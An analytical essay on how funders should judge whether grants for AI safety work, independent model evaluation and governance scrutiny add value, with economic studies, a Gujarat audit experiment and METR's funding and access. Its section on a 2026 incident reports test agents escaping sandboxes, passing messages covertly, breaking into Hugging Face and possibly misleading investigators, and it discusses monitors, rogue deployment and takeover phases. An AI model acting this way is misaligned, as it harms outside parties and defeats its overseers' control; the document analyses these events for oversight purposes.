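Economists have also long studied whether publicly funded research replaces companies' own. The review *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* covered 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent". The results may be mixed partly because outside research produces several things, and companies respond differently to each.

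Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, separated three of them: university patents, newly trained PhDs and published papers. They studied listed American companies that did research between 1980 and 2015, and they too used changes in federal funding that followed the politics of appropriations committees. The table shows how a company responded to an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in patents or dissertations relevant to its business.

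| Increase in | Company patents | Company papers | Scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |

University papers on their own had little effect. This finding comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, but *Management Science* has since accepted a version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, with consistent results.

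If AI safety works similarly, a grant that produces a finished tool is more likely to replace a developer's own work than a grant that trains researchers, some of whom the developer will hire. But the 51% figure is not an estimate for AI. Arora and colleagues think the fall was partly due to competition from startups that sell university inventions, and a charity that gives away a safety tool creates no such competitor. They also found that companies at the technological frontier responded less to outside inventions, and frontier AI developers are such companies by definition.

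Public money can also increase private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 5–6% more privately funded research. However, the study measured private spending in the same industries or firms that received the government money, which could pay for laboratories and training that the firms then used for their own projects. A grant to a nonprofit doesn't pay for a developer's laboratories or training.

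### The argument that outside work replaces developers' work

The forum essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* goes much further than these studies. In its model, developers fund safety work only as far as it is profitable, so outside money for commercially useful work almost completely replaces their own spending.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would pay for ten monitoring projects. If a charity pays for three similar projects and publishes the results, the developer can use them for free and funds only seven more. Either way, ten projects get done. In the formula, p is close to 1 and d is close to zero, so the grant adds almost nothing. The developer will probably spend the money it saves on making its models more capable. Because the results are public, other developers may save money too.

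According to the essay, this saving isn't very important while safety budgets are small, and the argument doesn't apply to work that would help prevent a catastrophe but does little for a company's business. The essay also says that careful reasoning about counterfactuals would lead to the same conclusions, so a funder who estimates p and d properly has already accounted for the argument and shouldn't subtract anything more.

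The argument depends on developers seeing their commercial interest and acting on it promptly. The events of July 2026 showed that a developer can fail to do so for months and then change course within weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong in a July 2026 test of how well several of the company's models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

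Agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, used it to reach the internet and pooled what they learned. Some searched other companies' servers for answers. On 11 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face using login credentials they had found online and previously unknown flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. They also obtained some private data. Many already had the code they needed, but wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

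OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have stopped them. It used an automated monitor to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That calculation may overstate the system's effectiveness, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Even so, another grant to invent such monitors would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the technology but no rule requiring its use on internal tests. A funder should estimate p separately for inventing a safeguard and for using it.

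### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. It has put more computing power into monitoring, tightened its sandboxes and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that this work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also revising its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

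It is not clear how much of this the break-in caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework already committed the company to pausing in that case, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A later OpenAI statement mentions only the break-in as the occasion for the pause. The split matters little to a funder, because both developments made weak safeguards more damaging to OpenAI and made the company more likely to pay for better ones.

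This can greatly change what a grant adds. A project to extend monitoring to developers' internal tests might be worth 100. Before July, a funder might have put p at 0.3 and the delay at 18 months, so the grant would have added 85. After July, with p at 0.9 and a delay of three months, the same grant adds about 18. These numbers are guesses, but a funder who approved the project in June and pays for it in October without redoing the estimate may be funding work that OpenAI now does itself.

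Other developers may have had a similar shock. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. That gives them a reason to spend more, but it isn't evidence that they have.

The shift also seems to favour some kinds of work over others. An incident can raise p sharply for better monitors but much less for outside scrutiny of what managers knew and when. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and the following week, when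 agents broke into OpenAI's own research cluster.

### Whether it matters who does the work

The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a developer's version of a project is equal to the outside version apart from the delay. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI regards the problem as "mostly prosaic" and that its technical report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote a good deal of it. If the criticism is right, OpenAI will fix the failures it has seen but overlook the tendencies that caused them.

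The forum essay raises the same worry. It argues that people who care about catastrophic risk do better safety work than people who chase measurable targets, and that developers should have such people on staff to keep from hiding problems instead of fixing them and ending up with deceptive AI. OpenAI may have fewer of these people than before. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people who had recently left, including OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

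To account for this, suppose the developer's version would be worth only a fraction r of the outside version. The grant then adds V[1 − p·r·(1 − d/T)]. With r at one half, a grant for the monitoring tool adds about 71 instead of 42, well above the figure for the audit. If nobody would trust a test's result when the developer paid for it, r is close to zero, and the developer's willingness to pay hardly affects what the grant adds.

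The value of r can be above 1. OpenAI has the models, the logs and the computing power, so a monitor that its own engineers build for its own systems may well be better than anything a nonprofit can offer. In that case the grant adds less than the basic formula suggests.

### Whether preventing incidents delays regulation

The forum essay's second argument applies even to work that developers would not have done. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety effort, including regulation. That effort reduces failures, so awareness fades and effort falls again. The essay compares this cycle to a thermostat. A grant that prevents visible failures lowers awareness, so it may only replace the effort that those failures would have provoked.

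The essay then takes a more uncomfortable step. If present safety efforts are too weak to prevent an eventual AI takeover, the best hope may be that large but survivable failures frighten governments into a treaty first. Work that prevents such failures would then be slightly harmful. The essay distinguishes three phases:

1. AI systems cannot take over, even without special controls.
2. They could take over without controls, but controls still hold them back.
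3. They can take over regardless, so everything depends on whether they are aligned or will accept correction.

The essay argues that it would be better if developers did not yet use some control techniques during phase 1, so that failures stay visible, and that controls become essential in phase 2. Its argument for waiting does not apply to research that hardly affects the number of visible failures, such as ambitious alignment projects and methods for verifying a treaty.

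The essay describes its phases as a simplification and notes that people may be very unsure whether AI systems could take over. It also notes that the thermostat works slowly and unevenly, and that governments may do too little or too much. It describes the harm as small because, without the grant, minor failures might prompt the same safety work and so prevent major failures anyway.

The most obvious objection is that incidents hurt people. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with a break-in. The essay's example of a useful warning is AI systems that copy themselves out of a company and hack more data centres and cryptocurrencies before someone contains them, but nobody can promise that the containment will work. A funder who holds back protective work because incidents can serve as warnings exposes other people to the harm, and the plan is safe only if everyone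 can tell phase 1 from phase 2 in time.

It is also doubtful that warnings lead to good policy. OpenAI itself went weeks without responding adequately to one. A team saw the message board in late May, but the people who handled the security problems of early July did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen. Effort rose only after agents had broken into another company. The essay can call this a delay, but a theory that allows for any delay, followed by too much or too little action, is hard to test. The later response may not last either. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the pause a good sign, but Axios adds that nothing guarantees that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time before they move on.

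The essay's Covid-19 example supports the same conclusion. The essay suggests that the world might now be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded advocacy groups had been warning about them beforehand. If so, even a pandemic was not enough warning on its own. This is a reason to fund people who can turn an incident into workable rules, as the essay recommends, but only a weak reason to let incidents happen. Companies may also offset grants for advocacy by lobbying harder in response. The essay's response is that this at least costs them money, and that the public distrusts them.

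A developer might also respond to better safety work by taking bigger risks, much as a driver with good brakes may go faster. *Notes on risk compensation* sets out a model in which this response can cancel some or all of the benefit, or outweigh it. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how developers behave.

*General equilibrium thinking*, another forum essay, sensibly recommends listing direct and knock-on effects separately in such cases, and informally rating confidence in the knock-on effects because they are less certain. For the monitoring tool, the direct effect is the 42 from the basic formula, which already includes the harm that the tool prevents. Suppose that the grant also makes a serious public incident two percentage points less likely, and that good regulation after such an incident would be worth 5,000 on the same scale. If one incident in ten led to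 good regulation, the lost chance of regulation would subtract 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 10, and the grant would still add 32. If half of them did, it would subtract 50, and the grant would do more harm than good. All these inputs are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often incidents lead to good regulation.

The two percentage points must be an effect of the grant itself. If a developer would soon have built the same tool, the tool would have prevented most of the same incidents anyway, so the lost regulation can't be attributed to the grant. The more likely developers were to do the work themselves, the less the worry about warning signs counts against the grant.

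## Paying for independent evaluation of developers' systems

Developers often pay outsiders to test their models. Finding a flaw before release saves the company trouble later, so it has good reason to hire capable testers and act on what they find. Testing that only advises the developer therefore rarely needs donor funding. The case for donor funding is stronger when a developer presents the results to regulators, customers or the public as evidence that its model is safe, because people who did not hire the tester then have to trust the results.

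Payment can bias the result even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose five competent evaluators use somewhat different methods, and only two of them would approve a new model for release. A developer that knows how they work can hire one of those two. The evaluator believes its own report, but the public hears an approval that most of the field would have refused. Over the years, the two lenient evaluators also win more contracts and train more newcomers in their methods.

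When a developer pays for its own audit, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the harshest evaluator in good faith or a convenient one. A donor's grant for independent evaluation is therefore almost as valuable even when the developer is willing to pay.

Finance offers some evidence that the worry is real. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

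### An experiment in changing who pays

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the water and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

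The scheme's safeguards required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. But before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 (roughly $480 at the study's exchange rate), so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

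The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

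| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements that could affect the auditor | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old rules, many false readings fell just below the legal limit. A reading above the limit could have led to a penalty, and one far below it might have looked suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly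 because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions.

The researchers introduced the new rules as one package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depended on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying the auditor extra on the side. Repeat measurements would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. A funder who copies only the pool should therefore expect a smaller effect.

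The Gujarat auditors compared smoke measurements with a legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator often has to judge a long argument about why a model is safe. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and paying them independently does not make up for a lack of access. The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, so a truthful report could have consequences. Even so, about 30% of plants under either set of rules filed no audit in a given year.

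The repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. A donor could pay a second evaluator to redo a random fifth of the tests that a developer's chosen evaluator had run. The second evaluator would need access to the same model. The first would not know in advance which results the second would check.

### Donors, developers, a levy or government

Four kinds of payer could support independent evaluation. The table compares them on the assumption that the evaluator is competent.

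| Payer | Independence | Access | Scale | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Strong, if they have no stake in a developer | Needs the developer's consent | Tens of millions of dollars so far | Grants end and donors' interests change |
| The developer | Weak, since it can pick and drop the evaluator | Quick, on the developer's terms | As large as the developer likes | Lasts while it suits the developer |
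| A levy on all developers | Strong, if someone else picks the evaluator | Needs a law or a binding contract | Can grow with the industry | Strong once it is in law |
| Government | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | A law can compel it | Could be large, but public testing bodies are small | Depends on budgets and elections |

Donors can act soonest, since they need no new law, and the evaluators they fund don't lose income when they criticise a company. It is fair to object that a very rich industry ought to bear this cost, but refusing to pay wouldn't usefully shift it to the developers, who would either pay evaluators of their own choosing or do without.

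A levy would address the complaint. All developers above a certain size would pay into a pool, and a body they don't control would choose the evaluators. For example, a 0.1% levy on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. The fate of the Frontier Model Forum's small, voluntary AI Safety Fund shows why payment should be compulsory.

The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves instead of charging the plants, so donors were in effect paying for audits that a court had made compulsory. Nobody tested a pool funded by a compulsory charge on the plants, but it would probably have given the auditors much the same incentives, provided that no plant could withhold its share after a bad report.

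Accounting uses a mixed arrangement. Listed companies in the United States hire and pay their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal, inspects those auditors. It is funded mainly by fees that the companies must pay. A similar body for AI could start sooner than a system that took over every evaluation. The evidence from Gujarat is a reason for caution, though, because checks on auditors work less well while the client can still choose a lenient one.

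Unlike donors, governments have the power to demand access to developers' systems. They also already fund some independent evaluation, on a modest scale. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, the nonprofit that has gone furthest with independent evaluation of frontier developers, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. But a government may care about only some dangers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues for a network of institutes at universities or nonprofits, with stable funding and their own computing resources, partly because security agencies would focus on national security and neglect subjects such as privacy.

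### METR's money

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has taken no money from AI companies and does not charge for its assessments. Its funding comes mostly from donations by individuals, pooled funds, and foundations such as Pew and Packard. It used to accept donations, within limits, from people who work at frontier developers, but now declines them.

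METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, its share of a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which will pay for risk assessments, investigations of incidents and studies of AI systems that help to build their successors. This money may arrive over several years, so $71 million is not an annual budget.

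Much of the money pays for staff. In an undated appeal for donations, Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained that its evaluators have to understand how developers train their models and build their safeguards. METR therefore has to hire people who could otherwise work for a developer, at a time when developers' pay was "skyrocketing". Donations directly support evaluators' independence, because an expert who can earn a decent salary at a nonprofit has less need to stay on good terms with a future employer.

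One reader replied to Barnes that METR did great work but was well placed to raise money from large mainstream donors, so individuals might do more good elsewhere. The $71 million committed since then strengthens that point. A funder considering METR now should ask what it would do with extra money that it can't already do. A smaller evaluator that could repeat some of METR's tests may be a better use of the same sum.

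METR does accept one thing of value from developers, free use of their models, which it calls "significant". Evaluators pay for models by the token, a small chunk of text, and complex tests use many tokens. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the activity of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, which took six days instead of the planned two.

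The Next Web concludes that the same company supplied the tool for the inquiry, was its subject and funded it. This is a little unfair, since METR's donors paid the salaries. A donor who worries about free credits can offer to pay for them. That would not have been difficult here, as $400,000 is less than 1% of METR's recent commitments.

Paying would not solve the harder problem that a model may mislead the people investigating it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about it. Using another company's model, or having people read a random sample of the messages, would have given them some protection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". A donor can help with that by paying for more trained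 investigators.

### METR's access

Even with money from donors, METR needs developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, made by DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team. METR says it occasionally evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement, but the list has no such report on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

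According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's early pre-release tests were informal, and METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. Some later agreements required METR to send evaluation reports to the company for approval.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a clear advance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies decided which private facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

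In the public report, METR looked for signs that AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected this to change within months. Four developers allowed METR to publish this finding, although no developer had an obvious commercial reason to commission such a finding about itself.

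But the companies kept a good deal of control:

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not say that it had taken part.
- A company could remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- All the companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor corrections and additions in response but did not ask for their consent.

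If companies can withdraw from an assessment unannounced, the report could badly mislead readers. Suppose that five companies join and the one with the worst results withdraws. The public reads a report on the other four and takes them as a fair sample of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but readers could not have known if it had. A funder could ask for a rule that the report state how many companies withdrew, even if it doesn't name them.

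METR also said that its work depends on keeping the companies willing to cooperate, and that this influenced the offer of a silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says that no redacted information was important to them, apart from exceptions it noted.

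A reader commented on the online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This seems right, and donor funding cannot remove that weakness. The same reader says that METR held back unflattering claims to protect its relationships. METR's own account is milder, because a careful researcher would leave out a claim she could not defend, whoever was paying. The reluctance to compare companies is more worrying, because customers and regulators would want to know which developer has the weakest safeguards, and a developer near the bottom would have the most reason to object.

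METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which it sends to supporters, describes the assessment more confidently than the assessment report does. It calls the assessment the most rigorous of its kind to date, while the assessment report says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements can be true, since earlier assessments were not very rigorous. A funder should read the assessment report's caveat before relying on METR's description to supporters.

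METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. For a funder, a change in those standards would be a better measure of progress than the number of companies that take part, because the second report will have the same gap as the first if companies can still withdraw without public notice.

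### A standard-setter, a contractor and a benchmark

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of frontier developers normal. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. The full $13 million works out to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs, a useful figure for judging other budgets in this field.

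AVERI works on what an audit should contain. Its launch paper, which has more than 30 co-authors, proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the tests developers already commission. Level 4 would give countries enough assurance to rely on in a treaty. Funders could use the scale to set a more specific goal for a grant than "more evaluation", such as moving one developer up a level. Applicants would then have to explain what new access the evaluator would get and how.

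The institute doesn't intend to become a large audit firm, although Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for a few pilot audits. Brundage describes the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped found, as an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one. He also suggests a version of the PCAOB for AI that could impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

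AVERI's independence rests mainly on having many donors, none of whom provides most of its money. They include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that would benefit if audits became common. AVERI also takes gifts from current non-executive staff at frontier developers, and five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered it free use of their models. These ties matter less for a body that writes standards than for one that judges particular companies, so they would matter more if AVERI moved from pilots to regular audits.

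Irregular, a venture-backed security company, tests models for developers as a business. Developers need to know what attackers could do with their models, and a security firm that misses serious weaknesses will lose its reputation and its clients. Irregular therefore has a commercial reason to be thorough, and donors have little reason to pay for such contracts. A contractor's report should carry less weight with the public than with the client, because the client usually decides what the contractor examines and which findings the report includes.

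The dispute over FrontierMath shows that a developer's payment for a benchmark can damage trust even when nothing suggests the results are false. The research organisation Epoch AI released the benchmark, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, a record. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying.

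Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said that its contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The gap between that and OpenAI's record score doesn't prove cheating, since OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power. But readers who saw only the record score had no reason to ask about the contract, the verbal agreement or the test conditions.

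The benchmark was good enough that other researchers kept using it. A donor could have preserved its quality and credibility by paying for it from the start, or by insisting on three ordinary terms: disclosure on the first day, no advance access for any company, and a written ban on training on it. The last two would have restricted how OpenAI could use the benchmark, so it had no reason to propose them.

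### Whether promises and laws will fill the gap

In September 2026, developers promised more than they had before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators to work inside the companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see internal models and documents that no outsider sees, and could notice a problem months before a release. Evaluators have already spent about three weeks at a time inside Anthropic and OpenAI, testing their internal monitoring.

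An evaluator who works in the company's office every day may also come to think as its staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results give some hope that better incentives can counter this, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An embedded evaluator should have an outside employer that pays the salary, moves evaluators between companies and can publish without the host's permission.

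On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but there will be no regulator as there was in Gujarat.

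California has gone further with two laws, both of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law gives the responsible agency until 1 January 2028 to act on their selection and regulation, and requires working groups on standards, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Designated organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year.

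The summary of the final law mentions no duty for developers to use such an organisation and no public money to pay for one. Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The summary no longer includes that protection. Its removal means developers won't look for the most lenient certifier to obtain it, but it also weakens demand for certification.

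AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers. Auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards. The final summary contains no such waiting period, so an auditor could apparently give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

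Auditors will pay annual fees to be on the register. The fees will fund the register but not the audits, and a developer may still choose and pay its own auditor. A funder who supports an evaluator in California should check whether the evaluator's work will count as a covered audit and, if so, budget for registration, because the fee and paperwork will burden a small nonprofit more than a large accounting firm.

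Donors have also shaped these laws. *SB 813* (2026), a January analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source, the California legislature's term for the group that proposed it. Fathom also funds AVERI. This is normal for advocacy, and nobody has to hide it. But if one donor backs the law, the standards and later some of the verifiers, those verifiers will find it awkward to say that the system doesn't work.

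The European Union has stronger powers. Kahn notes that its code of practice for general-purpose models calls on developers of the riskiest ones to give outside evaluators free access. The Next Web reports that 60 independent experts joined a scientific panel in June 2026. If a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the panel can issue an alert that allows the European Commission to use its powers to investigate. These arrangements leave open who would pay for the computing that a large investigation needs.

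Insurers could also create demand for independent evaluation. An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a direct interest in accurate audits, because it must pay if a danger the audit missed causes harm. It might therefore choose stricter auditors than the developer would. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting the proposed FRONTIER Act points out that insurers currently have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks. Donors could pay for the first assessments, and insurance premiums could fund later ones. This would work less well for the worst outcomes, because no insurer could cover the losses from a worldwide catastrophe, so insurers would have no reason to examine that risk closely.

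Access and rules for independent evaluation are improving on paper, but funding that the evaluated company doesn't control still comes mostly from donors, with some from governments. California's laws will not take full effect until 2028 and 2029. The case for a two- or three-year grant for independent evaluation is therefore strong in late 2026. A longer commitment should include a review date, since a levy or a public budget could take over the funding.

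### Signs that an evaluator has lost its independence

No evaluator with deep access is completely independent, and one that openly reports its compromises may look worse than one that keeps quiet. A funder should therefore look at conduct as well as disclosures. These signs should prompt questions:

- One company provides so much of the evaluator's money, free model use or work that the evaluator couldn't afford to lose it.
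- The company can veto the conclusions, or the evaluator doesn't say what kinds of material the company removed.
- The evaluator reveals a payment or a restriction only after its work is already public, as happened with FrontierMath.
- Its criticism becomes milder between the draft that the company sees and the published report, with no new evidence to explain the change. A funder can ask to compare the two in confidence.
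- It publishes harsh findings about companies that give it nothing and gentle ones about those that give it access.
- Its staff regularly take jobs at companies that they have just assessed.
- It has stopped proposing tests that a company might refuse. This is hard to see from outside, so a funder should ask which requests for access the evaluator made in the past year and which ones the company turned down.
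- Its results are consistently more favourable than those of a second evaluator who repeats the same tests, or they keep landing just inside the threshold at which the developer would have to add costly safeguards. In Gujarat, this pattern gave the auditors away.

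## Paying for scrutiny of how developers are governed

Groups that scrutinise how companies are governed rely mostly on corporate filings, court records and old announcements. Anyone can read a corporate filing, whereas an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. These groups check companies against their published safety commitments, grade them against one another, file complaints with regulators, and press legislators to turn promises into law. The work is cheap because it needs little computing power.

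Checking whether a developer has kept a promise can take only an afternoon, but someone has to keep track of what was promised. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi compared the terms with the pledge. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI had presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge.

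Journalists do similar work, sometimes on a scale no watchdog could match. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is having a really weird week* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) But a reporter usually moves on to another story, while a watchdog can maintain an archive, file a complaint and ask again when the regulator doesn't answer. A grant applicant should be able to explain what it would do that the press doesn't.

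### The Midas Project

The Midas Project is a useful case because it was so small. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 after working for animal-welfare organisations. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he discussed using the tactics of animal campaigns on AI companies. Early on, he told a potential donor that the project had about $50,000 in its bank account and pending grants, enough for roughly a year. In 2025 he was still its only employee.

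In June 2025, the group published *The OpenAI Files* with another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project. The 50-page report collects evidence about OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' integrity and its safety practices. It also calls for reforms to make the company's leadership more accountable (Fortune, 2025). The material includes hundreds of published sources and confidential conversations with former employees. The two nonprofits said they had received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other OpenAI competitor, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). OpenAI declined to comment.

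Johnston described the report as an archive that leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, but his co-publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, was less restrained. Its press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), calls OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and accuses Altman of repeated lying. A sceptical reader who sees the press release first may never open the archive, so a funder should ask who will write the publicity as well as who will write the report.

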